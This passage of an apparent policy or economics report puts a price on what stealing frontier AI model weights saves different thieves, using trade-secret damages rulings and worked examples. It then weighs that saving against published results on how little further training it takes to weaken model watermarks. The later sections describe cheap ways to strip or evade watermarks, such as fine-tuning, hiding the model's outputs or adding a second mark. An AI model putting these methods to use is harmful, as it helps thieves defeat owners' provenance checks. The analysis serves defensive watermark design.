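A thief who would soon have developed the same thing gains mainly time. In the Epic case, the Seventh Circuit accepted that Tata had gained a head start but let the jury value that head start at the adjusted cost of development instead of estimating how many months Tata had saved.

The alternative is to count only what the thief earned during the head start. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a Federal Circuit ruling on that period in a dispute between two chip companies, ams-OSRAM and Renesas. Under the ruling, the head start ends when somebody could have reverse-engineered the secret, even if the defendant did so later.

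Studying a frontier model's answers won't normally reveal its exact weights. But a defendant might argue that its head start ended when an equally good free model came out. That argument is strongest for a rival that already had the staff, chips and research results to build its own model. A newcomer would have had to pay for all of these, so a few months' profit could understate what it saved.

### One stolen model, five awards

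Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model. The final training run costs $100 million, experiments $200 million, data $60 million and staff $140 million. Of the experiments, $80 million worth were for a later model. By the time of the theft, computing costs half as much, and the thief pays its staff half what the owner does. Adjusting the total as Epic's and Tata's experts did gives:

| Step | Running total |
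|---|---|
| Owner's whole spending | $500 million |
| Leave out experiments for the later model | $420 million |
| Use today's computing prices | $310 million |
| Use the thief's rates of pay | $240 million |

The remaining experiments account for $60 million of the total. If a third of them failed and the court excluded their cost, the total would fall to $220 million.

The thief uses the weights for six months, makes $5 million a month and costs the owner $50 million in lost profit. An injunction then ends the use. The weights never become public, and an equally good free model appears four months after the theft.

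| Approach | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's whole spending | no adjustments | $500 million |
| Motorola | larger of $30 million and $50 million + $240 million | $290 million |
| Epic, avoided costs alone | adjusted cost | $240 million |
| Syntel | owner's lost profit only | $50 million |
| Head start in months | 4 months × $5 million | $20 million |

The highest award is 25 times the lowest. The Fifth Circuit's approach to avoided costs would also lead to an award of $240 million, perhaps with a narrower injunction. Adding punitive damages at the legal maximum would triple the total in any row.

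The Syntel result depends heavily on how the thief used the model. It fits a company that used the weights for a few contracts and then stopped. If the thief instead sold access to the model as a rival product, or posted the weights online as LLaMA's leaker did, the Second Circuit might allow avoided costs too.

### Before the theft and after it

Courts calculate damages after the owner has found the thief and proved its case. By then the evidence may show how long the thief used the model, how much it earned and when a free equivalent appeared. Somebody deciding whether to steal a model has to guess all of this, and may never have to pay:

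**Expected payment = chance of having to pay × award**

In the invented case, the thief expects to save $240 million before the costs of the theft. A 10% chance of having to pay that amount back reduces the expected saving by only $24 million. With maximum punitive damages, the thief would owe $720 million, but the expected payment would equal the saving only if the chance of paying reached one in three.

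Judge Hamilton raised a similar concern in the Comet case. He wrote that if thieves could pay the avoided costs and keep the secret, a company might rationally steal first and pay later to spare itself the risk and delay of doing its own research. Criminal law adds some deterrence. An organisation convicted of stealing a trade secret faces a fine of up to three times the secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years.

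Even an owner that wins may struggle to collect. According to the Seventh Circuit, Hytera deleted stolen documents, presented fabricated evidence about its research costs and was slow to pay the royalties the trial court had ordered. A foreign intelligence agency or an anonymous leaker may never pay anything, so the prospect of damages would barely reduce what such a thief expects to gain.

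## The saving compared across the cases and the removal cost it implies

Courts award damages after a theft, and some thieves never pay them. A watermark has to deter the theft beforehand, by costing more to remove than the thief saves by stealing the weights. The ten cases provide monetary estimates of different parts of that saving.

### Ten cases side by side

| Case | Input | Best recent figure | How obtained | What a thief saves |
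|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra | Final run | $78 million for GPT-4, at rental prices | Outside estimate from chips and prices | All, if it would have rented |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Final run | $5.6 million | Company's GPU-hours at an assumed price | All |
| OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai | Experiments | 77–90% of development compute | Company spending minus estimated final runs | Part |
| BLOOM and OLMo | Experiments | 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours | Developer's own logs | Part, or none with the recipe |
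| Grok 4 | Final run, with reinforcement learning | $490 million | Outside estimate | All from the finished model, perhaps half from the base |
| Anthropic settlement | Data | $1.5 billion settlement; $80–500 million a year for human-made data | Court order; suppliers' revenue | None of the settlement, part of the rest |
| Meta's hiring drive | Staff | $1.28 million per person per year, at Anthropic | Company accounts | Part |
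| Anthropic's delay | Time | 6–12 months until a free equivalent | Judgement of Anthropic's head | Part, depending on the thief |
| LLaMA and Miqu | Final run | $2 million for the largest LLaMA | Meta's GPU-hours at an assumed price | All until Llama 2 came out, then none |
| Court rulings | Avoided development cost | $56 million, upheld in 2025 | Expert's estimate | Part |

The figures can't be added together, because they concern models of very different sizes and four of them are the cost of a final training run. The largest figure is Anthropic's settlement, none of which counts as a saving for a thief.

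The final run used less than half of development compute in nearly every case where both were recorded. It took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the spending at the three companies, and 18% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. The exception is Ai2's earlier OLMo record, where final runs used two thirds of the energy, but that record mostly covered pretraining. Denain and Wu counted a base model only once when a company had also released a tuned version of it, and they left out models that a company had sold to customers without releasing, both of which could affect the company shares. They expect the omission to matter little because the unreleased models were probably small additions to released ones.

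The cost of the other computing varies across the cases. The three companies' development multiples range from about 4 to about 10, so the same final run could imply more than twice as much development compute at one company as at another. Data costs vary sixfold but are small compared with the computing costs of a frontier model. The value of time varies most and has the weakest evidence, because it depends on what the thief would do with the extra months.

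### A rival, a state laboratory and a small firm

Suppose a developer has just finished a model whose final training run cost $500 million at rental prices, about as much as Grok 4's. An equally good free model will appear in six to twelve months. Three thieves want the weights. The amounts below leave out damages because a thief removes a watermark to avoid paying them, so counting damages and the removal cost would charge the thief twice.

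The first thief is a rival at the frontier with its own staff and chips. Its assumptions are:

- **Final run:** the rival would otherwise train a similar model itself. Each attempt has an 80% to 100% chance of working, so the expected cost is $500 million to $625 million. Its chips have other paying uses, so the rental price applies.
- **Experiments:** it has done most of them already, and the rest would cost at most half a final run.
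- **Data:** it buys similar data anyway, and would spend at most $50 million more.
- **Staff:** the run would occupy 100 to 300 people for three months at Anthropic's average pay.
- **Time:** it gets the model two to four months sooner, and each month brings $25 million to $100 million in extra profit.

The second thief is a state-backed laboratory with good engineers and too few chips:

- **Final run:** it can get more chips, at one to two times the normal price.
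- **Experiments:** it has not done them. If half of the other computing at MiniMax and OpenAI went towards later models, the remaining half comes to between 1.7 and 4.7 final runs. That already includes failed runs, so the final run needs no allowance for them.
- **Data:** it needs a complete set.
- **Staff:** it would employ 300 to 1,000 people for a year at $150,000 to $300,000 each.
- **Time:** intelligence or military uses have no market price, so the table leaves this blank.

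Both must still pay for the theft and for engineers to get the model running. The laboratory pays more because it also has to adapt the model to its own hardware.

| $ million | Rival | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 500–625 | 500–1,000 |
| Experiments | 0–250 | 860–4,700 |
| Data | 0–50 | 80–500 |
| Staff | 30–100 | 45–300 |
| Time | 50–400 | not priced |
| What the thief must still pay | 10–50 | 50–150 |
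| **Saving** | **530–1,415** | **1,335–6,450** |

The lowest saving combines the low end of every input with the high end of the remaining costs, and the highest does the reverse, so neither is likely. At both ends, the largest item is the final training run for the rival and experiments for the laboratory. Experiments are also the item with the poorest evidence.

The theft saves the laboratory the cost of building the model only if it would otherwise have built it. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final run takes 250 million GPU-hours. A laboratory with 20,000 chips to spare would need 17 months for that run alone, and the free model would arrive first. Unless it could buy many more chips, it would do better to wait. The theft then saves it six to twelve months of waiting, which is worth at most what its government would pay to have the model that much sooner. If that is $1 billion, the laboratory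 gains no more than that, even if building the model would have cost $5 billion.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to the third thief, a small firm that could never build the model. Without the theft, it would use a free model or buy access to a better one rather than spend $500 million on a training run, so the theft doesn't spare it any development costs. Its gain is the difference between the stolen model and the next best one it could have had.

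Suppose the stolen model initially earns the firm $100,000 to $500,000 a month more than the best free one, and this advantage falls evenly to zero over six to twelve months:

**Worth to the firm = ½ × extra profit in the first month × months until a free equivalent**

That gives $300,000 to $3 million. If the engineers who set up and maintain the model cost $200,000 to $500,000, the firm saves between nothing and $2.8 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of the final run.

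The theft may save even less if the owner sells access. Suppose the firm would otherwise pay the owner $50,000 a month. A stolen model the size of K2-Horizon's flagship would need two rented servers, which cost about $23,000 a month. The theft would then save $27,000 a month, or about $240,000 over nine months, and the engineers' pay could use up all of it.

### The removal cost that would deter each thief

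Much of the research on watermarks considers a watermark strong if removing it costs at least as much as retraining the model. If retraining means only the final run, a thief who pays that much still saves a lot by avoiding the cost of the experiments. The table uses each company's share to estimate the cost of the hypothetical model's development compute, then subtracts a removal cost of $500 million.

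| Final run's share of development compute | Development compute | Left after paying for removal | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 77% |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $4.1 billion | $3.6 billion | 88% |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | $5.2 billion | $4.7 billion | 90% |

On these figures, removal would have to cost about as much as four to ten final training runs to cancel the saving on computing, and more to cancel the savings on data, staff and time as well.

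There is a good objection to this. As with any follower, experiments that the thief could have skipped by learning from other developers aren't part of the saving. The threshold then depends on how many experiments the thief could have skipped:

**Threshold in final runs = 1 + (development multiple − 1) × share of experiments the thief would have had to pay for**

| Multiple taken from | Pays for all | Pays for half | Pays for a tenth | Pays for none |
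|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 10.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1 |

The objection is strong in the rival's case. The rival has already paid for its own research, so the computing threshold is between one and two final training runs, and retraining is a reasonable standard.

A large discount for what can be learned for free works less well for a follower. MiniMax and Z.ai were followers, yet they spent 3.4 and 7.1 times as much on other computing as on final runs. Those bills already leave out what they had learned for free, so a second large discount for it would be a mistake. The work for later models should be subtracted, but nobody outside the companies knows how much there was. If it was half of the other computing, a follower's threshold is roughly three to five final runs.

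For the state laboratory, chip time is a better measure than money. If it pays double for chips, the chips it uses to remove the watermark also cost double, so the threshold measured in final runs doesn't change. But because chips are scarce, a removal that took a tenth of the final run's computing would occupy its 20,000 spare chips for seven weeks.

A free model of similar ability lowers the removal cost needed to deter any thief. If somebody releases a base model as good as the owner's, and post-training made up half of the final run, the rival would need to spend only $250 million to finish its own model. If the free model is as good as the owner's finished one, stealing saves nothing and there is no theft to deter, so a watermark that was too weak on the day of the theft can be unnecessary a year later.

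A removal cost of $3 million would be enough to deter the small firm. That protection fails if someone else pays to remove the watermark, because a clean file costs almost nothing to copy. If 200 such firms would each gain $2 million, a thief who cleaned the file once and sold it to all of them could collect up to $400 million. An owner who wants to deter that thief has to consider what all the buyers together would pay.

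### What removal has cost in tests

Published tests on open-weight language models indicate that weakening a watermark costs far less than one final training run. In most of them, researchers watermark a small model, train it further on ordinary text or exercises, and measure how many of its answers the owner's detector still recognises.

*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, November 2026) reports the newest result, from tests of the OpenStamp watermark on two models with 7 billion weights each. Further training on about 2 million tokens cut the share of texts detected from 94.8% to 28.8% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 11.6% for Mistral's model. That is about a millionth of the 2 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. Compressing the models, as Miqu's leaker did with that model, or deleting 30% of each layer's weights left detection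 almost unchanged.

The further training did no obvious harm, and both models became slightly better at predicting a set of reference texts. Shekhar and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how often the detector could miss a marked text after such changes, but the limit was 100% in every test, so it gave no guarantee.

These numbers make removal look cheaper than it is for a thief, because the tests measure detection from a single short text, while an owner who suspects a model is stolen can generate hundreds. At a detection rate of 29%, the detector should flag about 29 of 100 texts from the stolen model. It should flag at most one of 100 from an unmarked copy of Llama 2, since it flagged none of the 500 texts from each unmarked model. Even a rate of 11.6% would stand out, so an owner testing many texts could still detect either watermark.

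The owner needs to know how often the detector flags unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues warn that OpenStamp's score on unmarked text varies with the source, so no single false-alarm rate applies to every model. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this for a different watermark by marking three models separately. Each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and 0.4% to 1.3% of those from the other two.

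*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) compared five older watermarks on Llama 2 and found that they faded quickly. After 500 steps of training all the weights on general web text, the detectors caught between 9% and 48% of marked texts, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked ones. Training on mathematics weakened detection less, except on mathematical text. Blending the marked model with the unmarked original also weakened the watermarks, but a thief who steals a secret model doesn't have the original.

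Newer watermarks last longer but still fade with training. The watermark that Xue and colleagues propose was still detectable in 70% of texts after 300 steps of training on mathematics and in 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for earlier watermarks. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes a watermark for models that, like DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their weights for each token. After 1,000 steps, its detector still caught 60% to 66% of texts, while detection of two older watermarks fell to between 17% and 39%. Most of the loss came in the first 500 steps, after which detection levelled off, so a thief might gain little from paying for more training.

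Teaching a watermark with more data also helps it survive further training. Gloaguen and colleagues taught one watermark to a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, detection was 79% to 84%, compared with 73% for the usual version. The gain is small for more than 200 times as much data, but the owner of a $500 million model could afford the extra training.

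Several recent papers report that watermarks meant to identify a model, rather than its texts, survive almost intact. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) found nearly all of its hidden code still readable after training on three sets of instructions. *SEAL* (2025) reports errors in only about 1% of its code after several kinds of attack, including training a new model on the marked model's answers. *PREE* (2025) reports a weaker result, with its mark recognisable more than half the time after further training that nearly erased two older marks. In each case the watermark's designers chose the attacks, which may be easier to survive than those of a thief who knows the design and has money to spend.

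The most durable evidence of copying is a trace of the order in which the model saw its training data, which the owner doesn't have to plant. The trace exists because models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, looked for it in models that others had trained further. In one version of the OLMo model with 7 billion weights, it survived another 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, more than Llama 2's entire pretraining. An unrelated model would match this clearly less than once in 10,000 tries. To run the test, the owner must have kept a record of the training order and has to put a lot of text through the suspect model, 256 million tokens in this case.

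The trace is much weaker when the owner sees only text that the suspect model has written. With 19 million tokens of such text, Kuditipudi and colleagues could still find faint signs after further training equal to 30% of the original pretraining. A more sensitive test needed only a few hundred tokens, but on very small models it stopped working once the further training reached 1% of the original pretraining.

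| Test | Further training, as a share of pretraining | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Shekhar and colleagues, Llama 2 | 0.0001% | Watermark found in 29% of short texts |
| Bakshi and colleagues, Llama 2 | 0.003% | All four watermarks weaker, OpenStamp least |
| Bakshi and colleagues, a cruder attempt | 0.04% | A badly damaged model |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, very small models | 1% | Too little for the more sensitive text test |
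| Kuditipudi and colleagues, a model with 6.9 billion weights | 30% | A faint trace in millions of tokens |

If cost is proportional to the amount of training, 0.003% of the invented model's final run costs $15,000. The rival saves at least $530 million by stealing the weights, about 35,000 times as much.

Results from small models may not carry over to a frontier model. Gloaguen and colleagues say it is unclear how far their GPT-2 experiment applies to larger models, and the watermark tests with reported model sizes all used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Larger models could hold traces better or worse, with a slight hint that they hold them better. Among 29 relatives of one model family, the four in which Kuditipudi and colleagues found the weakest evidence were all of the smallest size they tested. Even if a frontier model needed a thousand times the share of training that weakened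 the marks on Llama 2, removal would cost $15 million, which would deter the small firm but not the rival.

Lost quality could add much more to the removal cost than computing does. Three of the four models that nearly escaped detection by Kuditipudi and colleagues had become far worse at predicting text. Bakshi and colleagues tried a more drastic way of removing OpenStamp, and the model's error score was still 352 after 800 million tokens of repair work, up from 15 before the removal (lower is better). *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that further training removed its watermarks but made performance unstable and sometimes worse, so anyone doing this has to choose the data carefully and try many settings.

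These tests mostly measure how well a model predicts or writes ordinary text. A frontier model's most valuable skills come from long reinforcement learning, and careless further training could damage them without making its prose worse. If the thief had to repeat all of the post-training, and that was half of the final run, removal would cost about $250 million. The thief would also need the tasks and graders. No published test has measured this damage to skills on a frontier model, and it is the most likely reason removal would become expensive enough to matter to a rival.

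But an owner can't rely on removal cost alone, because a thief can look for a cheaper way around the watermark. Boenisch lists several, such as keeping the model's real outputs from the owner's test, or adding a second watermark so that a court can't tell who owns the model. If one of these costs $1 million, the watermark deters only thieves who would save less than that, even if removing it would cost as much as the final training run.
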